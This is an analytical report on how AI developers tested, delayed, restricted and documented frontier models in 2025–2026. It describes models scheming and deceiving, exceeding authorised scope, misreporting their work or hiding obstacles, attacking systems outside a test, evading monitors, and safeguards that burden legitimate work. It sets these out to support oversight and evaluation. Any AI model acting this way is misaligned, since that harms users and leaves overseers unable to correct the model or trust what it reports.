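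A developer can use outside advice without being bound by it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the model's system card, Apollo Research advised against releasing an early snapshot, even for use inside the company, because of how often it found the snapshot scheming and deceiving. Anthropic released a later version. It explained that the snapshot had been much too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that it was fairly confident its later fixes had dealt with Apollo's findings. The early test was valuable because it left time for repairs, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such unwelcome advice, but Anthropic, not Apollo, judged whether the repairs had worked.

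The public may also learn of a finding long after the developer does. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026 but did not report on those tests until 28 September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise by tampering with software that they relied on, although nobody had asked it to. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. The institute had tested Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, so ordinary customers were using a better-protected assistant. The publication date doesn't show when OpenAI learned of the results, but for 25 days after the launch, customers deciding whether to trust Astra as an agent did not have the institute's report.

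Some dangers arise before a developer has a release candidate to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers often received only the final version, shortly before launch. Such testers could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. They also could not see whether the company's monitors covered every use of a model or how staff responded to warnings.

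METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model before a launch. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies approved which private information METR could disclose.

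### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both described access like an employee's. In the difficult talks that followed, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Anthropic later became more flexible.

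Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic's other arrangements are more limited. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, but it needs approval to publish. Another evaluator, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue against such commercial ties.

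OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares the terms for two of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Redactions in narrow categories; no veto |
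| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Redactions of confidential information; special rules for what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Redactions of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

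METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, looking for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire, the fourth evaluator, will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

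Above all, the evaluators lack the chance to hear things by accident. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These rules guard against publishing rumours, but they also give OpenAI advance notice of who is raising concerns.

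In October, OpenAI fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, other staff may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

OpenAI replied to its critics that there are no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Under Transluce's current terms, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is useful because the committee can halt a release and needs a source of information that doesn't pass through management.

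The fullest findings so far come from a separate project that METR and Anthropic began before the September promises. METR studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also estimated that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

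METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration of AI development (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), which an outsider with only that version could not have discovered.

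Readers can't check METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is strong, because faster progress elsewhere would increase the danger METR described. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR in place of Anthropic.

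Anthropic still decides whether its models have crossed the threshold, and METR's view doesn't bind it. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A modest remedy would be to require developers to answer evaluators' objections in writing before releasing a model, as OpenAI answered the reviewers of gpt-oss.

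### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, but not Microsoft. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of checks that they agreed to:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use.
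2. An internal team that verifies the controls and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the audit reports and enforces repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The outside auditor examines a company's controls but doesn't have to approve individual models, so a company could launch one during an audit. Only the board committee is responsible for making managers act. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But an evaluator that investigates a few chosen questions for six weeks has a narrower job than an auditor that checks the whole system of controls, so the assessments may cover only part of those commitments.

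On 3 December, the companies agreed on a timetable with the government. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. An auditor that starts work on the last permitted day will have one month before that date, so some committees may hold their first meeting before the audit is finished.

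## Releasing in part, delaying and withholding

A developer with doubts about a model usually has options between releasing it to everyone and abandoning it. The developer can limit who uses the assistant or what the assistant will do, and loosen or tighten those limits later.

### Choices between yes and no

| Choice | What the developer does | Risk it removes | Evidence it can still gather |
|---|---|---|---|
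| Staged release | Widens access step by step | Large-scale harm from faults that show up early | How ordinary people use the model, and its common failures |
| Restricted features | Releases the model but blocks some uses | Harm from those uses, as long as the blocks hold | Ordinary use of everything else, and attempts to get past the blocks |
| Vetted access | Admits only people or organisations it has approved | Most misuse by strangers | How experts use the model on real problems |
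| Delay | Postpones the release until it has done more work | Harm to customers, for the time being | Further tests and use by staff |
| Cancellation | Gives up releasing that version | Harm to customers from that version | Test results that help with the next version |
| Rollback | Withdraws a released version and restores an older one | Further harm, but not harm already done | Records of what went wrong in real use |

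In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early text generator, in four steps from the smallest version to the largest, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. Anyone could keep a copy of each version, so OpenAI couldn't have reversed any step. A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop a staged release at any point.

Suppose a new version does harm in one of every 100,000 conversations, and users have 500 million conversations a week. A general release would lead to about 5,000 harmful conversations in the first week. If only 1% of users have the new version, there will be about 50, which is enough for a developer to notice if it is looking for them. But if the fault is 100 times rarer, it will probably not occur among those users that week. Staged release is also a poor way to learn about deliberate attackers, since a random 1% of users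 includes only about 1% of them.

Restricted features and vetted access work best when the danger is confined to a recognisable kind of task. A developer can block an assistant from writing cyberattacks and still sell it for drafting contracts. These measures are harder to use against a tendency to mislead users, because that might appear in any task.

Delaying or cancelling a release protects customers, but the company's staff may go on testing and using the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which postponing a public launch would not have prevented.

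### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable cybersecurity model, from general release and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Glasswing. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* observes that OpenAI and Google have also decided to reserve their strongest cyber configurations for vetted users. The analysts point out that the products businesses can buy off the shelf are therefore somewhat less capable than the developers know their models to be.

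The case for vetted access is that it gives defenders a head start. A model that finds unknown security flaws helps whoever uses it first, and defenders who get it early can repair some flaws before attackers learn of them. The head start helps less if the people who run the software are slow to install the repairs. Vetted access may also leave out a small hospital, or a volunteer programmer who maintains widely used software but has no contact with Anthropic.

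Anthropic's safety framework doesn't seem to have required the decision, because its promises to delay a release depend on whether a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research, not on the model's hacking skills. The company deserves credit for the decision, but outsiders can't count on it to make a similar one next time.

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safer version of Mythos, to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was "deliberately more conservative" with that release. This sequence supports the view that Anthropic was waiting for adequate safeguards, but it doesn't rule out other motives. Very capable models can be expensive to run, and a company short of computing capacity might also limit access for a few months.

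### GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. Astra was not among the models involved. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident is strong evidence that OpenAI's test environment was unsafe, but only weak evidence that its public products were.

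The incident changed what OpenAI had to do before it could release Astra. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved the isolation of its systems and expanded monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It waited longer to resume larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Axios reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

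After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and said so publicly the next day. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay the release. The government therefore probably did not order the delay, although it had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June.

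By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to assign the Critical rating, which roughly means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. On the second test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

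Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that let the attacker run commands on a person's computer when that person opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. These results are more persuasive than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised attacks on flaws that were still unknown.

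OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the rating, but it had been preparing for a Critical rating since 7 August. It encrypted the stored copies of the model, added monitors that alert staff who can stop a task, and at first let only some employees use new versions as coding agents. It built the monitoring for customers on the same system.

At launch, ordinary users could use Astra to review code for security flaws but not to write attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders later through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for approved security users.

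These restrictions relied on several layers. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker tried ten such jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. So Astra's refusals alone would not have been enough, and OpenAI also used classifiers, monitoring across conversations and stricter limits for accounts it considered risky.

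The safeguards also inconvenienced legitimate users. OpenAI warned that they might interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user could review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop. Axios reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that the safeguards burdened agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. Whether the safeguards were worth this burden depends on how many attacks they prevented, which is very hard to measure.

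OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it wasn't simply refusing to work.

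OpenAI's test was modelled on one incident, so its perfect score of zero is weak evidence about other situations. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, for example, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets. OpenAI's second line of defence, monitoring the model's reasoning, also had known gaps. The safeguards may well have been sufficient for ordinary customers, but the test result is little evidence of that.

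Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the delay was, because the company had not announced a launch date. The release came only 27 days after the company's first warning, and some of that time would have gone into ordinary preparation anyway.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to add the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, it cancelled the release.

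*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises the findings, which The Wall Street Journal first reported. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and in some cases did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking with the user. NDTV Profit adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. A week earlier, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving such tools.

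Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, but had not met the company's standard on scope and reporting.

Free Press Journal reported that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but it didn't name them. These accounts also omit the scores and the standard the model failed to meet. A small decline on a strict test would be a very different reason for cancelling a model than a large decline on an easy one. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the cancellation.

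OpenAI's decision concerned one model's behaviour, not the whole 6.1 series. The company's *Safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October, and links to the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions, but that approach was less suited to GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous skill was largely confined to one kind of work, which OpenAI could block. An agent that exceeds its instructions may do so during ordinary tasks such as booking travel or tidying files. OpenAI could have removed GPT-6.1 Astra's tools or made it ask permission at every step, but the model was meant to handle complex work with less human help. Asking permission also protects the user only if the agent accurately describes what it is about to do.

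### Persistence and staying within scope

Jain said of the cancellation that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The two faults Jain described may be connected to the improvement, because an agent that keeps trying will sometimes go past a limit.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks. It can finish 900 of them with the access it has, although some are difficult. A restriction prevents it from finishing the other 100, and in those cases it should stop and say so. The figures below are invented.

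| | Cautious agent | Persistent agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finishes a task within its permissions | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Breaks a restriction to finish the task | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Tasks finished by any means | 722 | 865 |

The persistent agent finishes 135 more tasks properly but breaks eight more restrictions, so it is the better agent only if breaking a restriction is less than about 17 times as bad as abandoning a task. That might be true of opening a document in the wrong folder, but it would not be true of deleting a customer's records.

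The last row shows how training could produce the fault. If a grader checks only whether the agent finished the task, it counts a run as a success even when the agent broke a restriction to finish. Reinforcement learning would then make such behaviour more common. The grader also has to check how the agent finished the task, and give credit when the agent was right to stop.

Misreporting makes the problem worse. Suppose users can undo 80% of the unauthorised actions they hear about. If the persistent agent reports all ten, two do lasting damage. If it hides five, all five do lasting damage, as does one of the five it reports. The harm triples, from two actions to six, although the agent has broken the same number of restrictions. A developer would therefore have good reason to treat honest reporting as a separate requirement, which greater persistence can't offset.

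An agent can avoid this trade-off by telling technical obstacles apart from limits that someone has set. When a program crashes, the user wants the agent to try another approach. A message denying access is usually a deliberate limit, and the agent should respect it.

One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra measured something close to this ability. An automatic reviewer rejected an agent's action, and the agent could then stop, look for a safer alternative, try a similar command, or exploit a weakness to get round the reviewer. Only the last two counted as failures, so the test didn't penalise an agent for continuing by permitted means. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. Together with its honest solutions to some of the ExploitGym tasks, this suggests that a model can become more capable and more likely to stay within limits at the same time.

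Many real limits are less clear, though. A user who asks for a report by tonight, "whatever it takes", may or may not want the agent to buy a $40 dataset. Asking first delays the work by a few minutes if the user is at the computer and by a whole night if not. A developer can make such cases less common by stating when the agent must ask, as OpenAI's confirmation policy does. But no list of rules will cover everything an agent might do, so the model still needs good judgement about what its user has allowed.

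### The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers waited a few weeks longer for a new Astra model. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might say it compared ten suppliers without mentioning that it couldn't open two of their websites. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this headed "Blocker Deception". The company said it was still investigating the cause when it released the models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

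This fault resembles one of those that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model may have had it to a much lesser degree, and failing to mention an obstacle is often less serious than misdescribing an action. But without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard its predecessor had failed or OpenAI applied a different one.

thezvi argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater evaluation awareness and its skill at evading some monitors support the first part of that argument. They don't show that the model's real behaviour got worse, only that similar scores are now weaker evidence that it stayed the same.

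In cybersecurity, OpenAI chose tighter restrictions. The models tried to attack V8 and Chrome through flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Infobae gives the share of attempts in which they managed to run code of their choice:

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 53.5% |

GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, costs developers a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. It still did much better on this test than the model whose release OpenAI had delayed in August. A developer may therefore soon have to extend safeguards it first built for an expensive model to its cheaper ones. Both GPT-6.2 models have a Critical rating in cybersecurity, although neither solved any of the 15 hardest challenges set by Irregular, an outside testing firm.

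In early tests, the new models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. It reserved the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals for Daybreak Red, a smaller group that it had approved separately. Although the new models are more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company admits that they are less useful even for permitted security work.

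### Caution and commercial interest

Calling a model too dangerous to release can also be good advertising, because it suggests to customers and investors that the company has something powerful. Giving access only to vetted users makes that access look like a privilege. A company's motives are easier to judge from what it gives up by restricting a model than from its stated reasons.

The pauses in training before GPT-6 Astra's launch are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was really concerned. The pauses delayed future models as well as Astra, and a company interested only in publicity could have announced the danger without stopping any work. They also came after OpenAI's own agents attacked another company. But that attack also gave OpenAI a commercial reason for caution, because another one would have severely damaged its business.

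The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI lost a new product on the eve of its developer conference, an awkward time to announce a failure. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, so the company still had a new flagship to sell. If GPT-6.1 Astra was only slightly better, OpenAI may have lost little by cancelling it. Selling businesses an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work may also have been a poor commercial decision.

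A commercial benefit doesn't make caution insincere, but it makes the decision weaker evidence of what the company would do when caution hurts its business. By November the commercial pressure was greater. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg, and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. OpenAI accepted a loss of usefulness in cybersecurity that its security customers would notice. It also launched GPT-6.2 Astra without knowing why the model left obstacles out of its reports. Short-term profit doesn't easily explain the first decision. Commercial pressure could explain the second, but so could a reasonable judgement that the fault was minor, and no public evidence shows which is right.

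On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause on the general release of new advanced models. The company gives up more by pausing than it would by cancelling a single version, because the pause also holds back models that might have passed their tests. How much revenue it loses depends on how long the pause lasts and whether competitors keep releasing new models.

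## What developers disclose about tests and decisions

A system card can include the results of a developer's tests, the methods used, the reasoning behind the decision to release the model and any dissent from that decision. For example, a result might be that an assistant gave unsafe answers to 3% of test prompts. The method would include where the prompts came from, who graded the answers and which safeguards were running. The reasoning would explain why 3% was considered low enough to release the model, and the dissent would be any objections from people who thought it was too high. Readers can't judge the decision from the results alone.

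### Three cards compared

In this table, 2 means outsiders get enough information to check the release decision, 1 means they get part of what they need, and 0 means they get nothing.

| Card | Results | Methods | Reasoning | Dissent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

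OpenAI's card for Astra includes some unfavorable results, such as the decline in monitorability. It describes the methods clearly enough for a reader to interpret most scores, but outsiders can't repeat the tests built from users' conversations. OpenAI also argues in the card that the worrying findings about monitorability came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade its monitors. A reader can weigh that argument, but the card doesn't say how large a decline would have stopped the launch.

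Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) summarises the card for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, the model did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour. But it answered slightly more factual questions incorrectly than Sonnet 5 did, and it was more likely to say something it believed to be false when under pressure. The summary doesn't explain why Anthropic found these declines acceptable.

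Anthropic explains its reasoning about weapons much more fully. It estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is no better than Opus 5, and much worse than Opus 5.5, at the work needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It therefore gave Sonnet 5.5 the same safeguards as Opus 5, without the broader limits on biology research that apply to Opus 5.5.

Because Anthropic published this reasoning and not just a list of scores, readers can check it. In its summary for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic rates Haiku "below" Opus 5 in this area but "well below" Sonnet 5.5. That suggests Sonnet 5.5 is better than Opus 5, the opposite of what Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet summary. This may only be loose wording, but Sonnet's lighter safeguards depend on the comparison, so the discrepancy is worth asking Anthropic about.

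Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives the everyday safety results mainly as percentage changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers learn whether the new model is better or worse than the old one, but not how often either gives an unsafe answer. Google's separate report on dangerous capabilities concludes that the model hadn't reached any of the critical levels in the company's safety framework.

None of the three earns a point for disclosing dissent. Outside testers' doubts about the evidence on Astra are public, but OpenAI doesn't disclose whether any of its safety staff opposed the launch. Developers can publish dissent, as Anthropic did in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which included Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early snapshot of the model.

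### From short cards to long ones

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each model, describing its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. This suited models with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. A general-purpose assistant has far more uses and can fail in far more ways, so the documents have grown longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 had 212 pages, according to ypyl's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026).

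OpenAI's cards are shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" and finds OpenAI's "stingy" by comparison. This is a fair complaint for a specialist, because the most interesting finding is often a minor result that a shorter document would leave out. For instance, in one part of one test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which are both much stronger overall.

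A long system card helps less with checking the release decision. To check it, a reader needs to know what result would have stopped the release, what the result was, and who judged it. These facts would fit on a page, and without them even a 200-page card is not enough. Few people can keep up with the long cards. Anthropic published at least seven cards between late May and October 2026, which would total nearly 1,500 pages if all were as long as the one for Opus 4.6.

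Anthropic's summaries are a sensible response, but Anthropic chooses what goes into them. The summary for Sonnet 5.5 features political balance and honesty, while the one for Haiku 5.5 features elections and the safety of agents, so someone choosing between the two models still has to read the full cards.

### Late and missing cards

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April. The company said that it had tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and calling it experimental did not reduce the risk to users. Google's explanation would have been reasonable if only a few hundred volunteers had been trying the model. The card was six pages long, and critics complained that it contained too little about safety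 to be useful.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model wouldn't get one because it was not a frontier model. The following month, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, it published some safety scores on its evaluations hub. Its reason for omitting the system card is sound for catastrophic capabilities, because a model weaker than its predecessors is unlikely to be the first to help someone build a weapon. But the reason doesn't cover everyday faults, since a less capable model can flatter users or mishandle a conversation about suicide just as badly.

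OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 together with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the accompanying card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks, including biological research, and that they could find no public safety tests of it. They had noticed the gap after mistakenly spending $6,000 to run a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. When they looked for official results to compare with their own, they found none.

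They later corrected an important part of their post. Pro versions had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro in 2025, and others had already objected. Pro also seems to run the Thinking model several times in parallel and select the best answer, so it is probably not a separate model.

OpenAI had explained its approach in the GPT-5 card, which treats results for the Thinking version as a guide to Pro's safety. This is reasonable for many tests. If a model reliably refuses to help with fraud, choosing among several of its refusals shouldn't make it helpful. Tests of dangerous ability are different. Suppose a model solves a laboratory problem in 30% of attempts. If a system makes five independent attempts and can always recognise a correct answer, it succeeds

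1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

of the time. OpenAI recognised this problem with GPT-5. Because the model was near the High threshold in biology, the company also ran its biology tests on the Pro version.

The critics overstated their case by calling Pro an untested model, but their main objection still holds, because people use the whole system, which can do more than the model inside it. Separate tests of Pro might have changed nothing if the Thinking model already had all the safeguards that a higher score would have required. OpenAI could have said so, and explained why, in a sentence or two of the GPT-5.4 card. Mahajan and the co-author themselves thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's classifiers.

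For smaller updates, developers sometimes extend an existing card. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) did this for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and its agent dots in appendices to the Astra card. This avoids repetition, but a customer interested in dots has to look in a document named after a different product.

Developers release many product changes without a model or system card. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code without changing the model's weights, and it gave users a full explanation only after weeks of complaints. A public log with the date and purpose of each change would have let users connect the assistant's decline with the changes that caused it. Such a log would take little work to keep, while a new card for every edited line of a system prompt would be excessive.

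Developers usually don't publish cards for models they never release, although those cards could be the most informative. A card for a released model shows only that its results were good enough. If OpenAI published the scores that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, readers could compare them with GPT-6.2 Astra's. Suppose the cancelled model had misreported its work in 12% of tests and its successor in 8%. If OpenAI applied the same standard to both and had no other objection, the highest rate it would accept would have to lie between 8% and 12%.

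### Corrections after publication

Developers revise their cards after publication and list the revisions, most of them small, in a change log. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed a score on an image-understanding test from 70.7% to 70.6%. In the Opus 4.8 card, it corrected a test's token budget from "a 1M token limit" to unlimited, which matters to anyone trying to repeat the test.

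A few corrections change what a result means. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on problems drawn from a mix of the public training and test sets of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, but originally wrote that it had used only the public training set. It corrected this on the day of publication. It also replaced the model's scores on the public test set, which partly reflected practice on those problems, with scores on a set that the model hadn't trained on.

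Anthropic also changed how the Opus 4.6 card describes an earlier commitment. The card had said the commitment covered "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", and Anthropic inserted "frontier" before "models", explaining that this matched the original wording. That is a good reason, but the narrower wording leaves out models that are more capable than Opus 4.5 without being at the frontier. Such models will become more common as the frontier advances.

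The Astra card changed more. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added caveats to its claims about alignment, rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded and, "to reduce confusion", removed a chart comparing models. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test wrongly. It also noted that it had updated some alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

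OpenAI is right to make such corrections, and logging them is much better than editing silently. But a log entry that records a chart's removal doesn't show what the chart contained, so readers need an old copy of the card to see it. Companies could solve this most simply by keeping every earlier version online. Timing also matters, because customers who adopted Astra in its first six days did so before the caveats were added, and few of them are likely to have reread the card.

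A model's reported score can change from one system card to the next. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. This makes it hard for outsiders to detect small declines that add up over several releases. They would need OpenAI to run an old model and a new one on the same test and publish both results.

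### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a report before or at release with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

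The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that one of a few specified kinds of incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition doesn't cover flattery, bad medical advice or needless refusals, so a developer could comply fully without publishing any results from its tests of how an assistant handles everyday work.

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't prescribe any particular test or set a level of risk at which they must hold back a model. A promise in a framework becomes a legal duty, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause, which also reduced what California could hold it to.

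The law also leaves large developers some control over when they have to report. They must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but they explain in their own frameworks what counts as a substantial modification. A company could plausibly argue that a Pro setting using existing weights is not a new model and so needs no new report.

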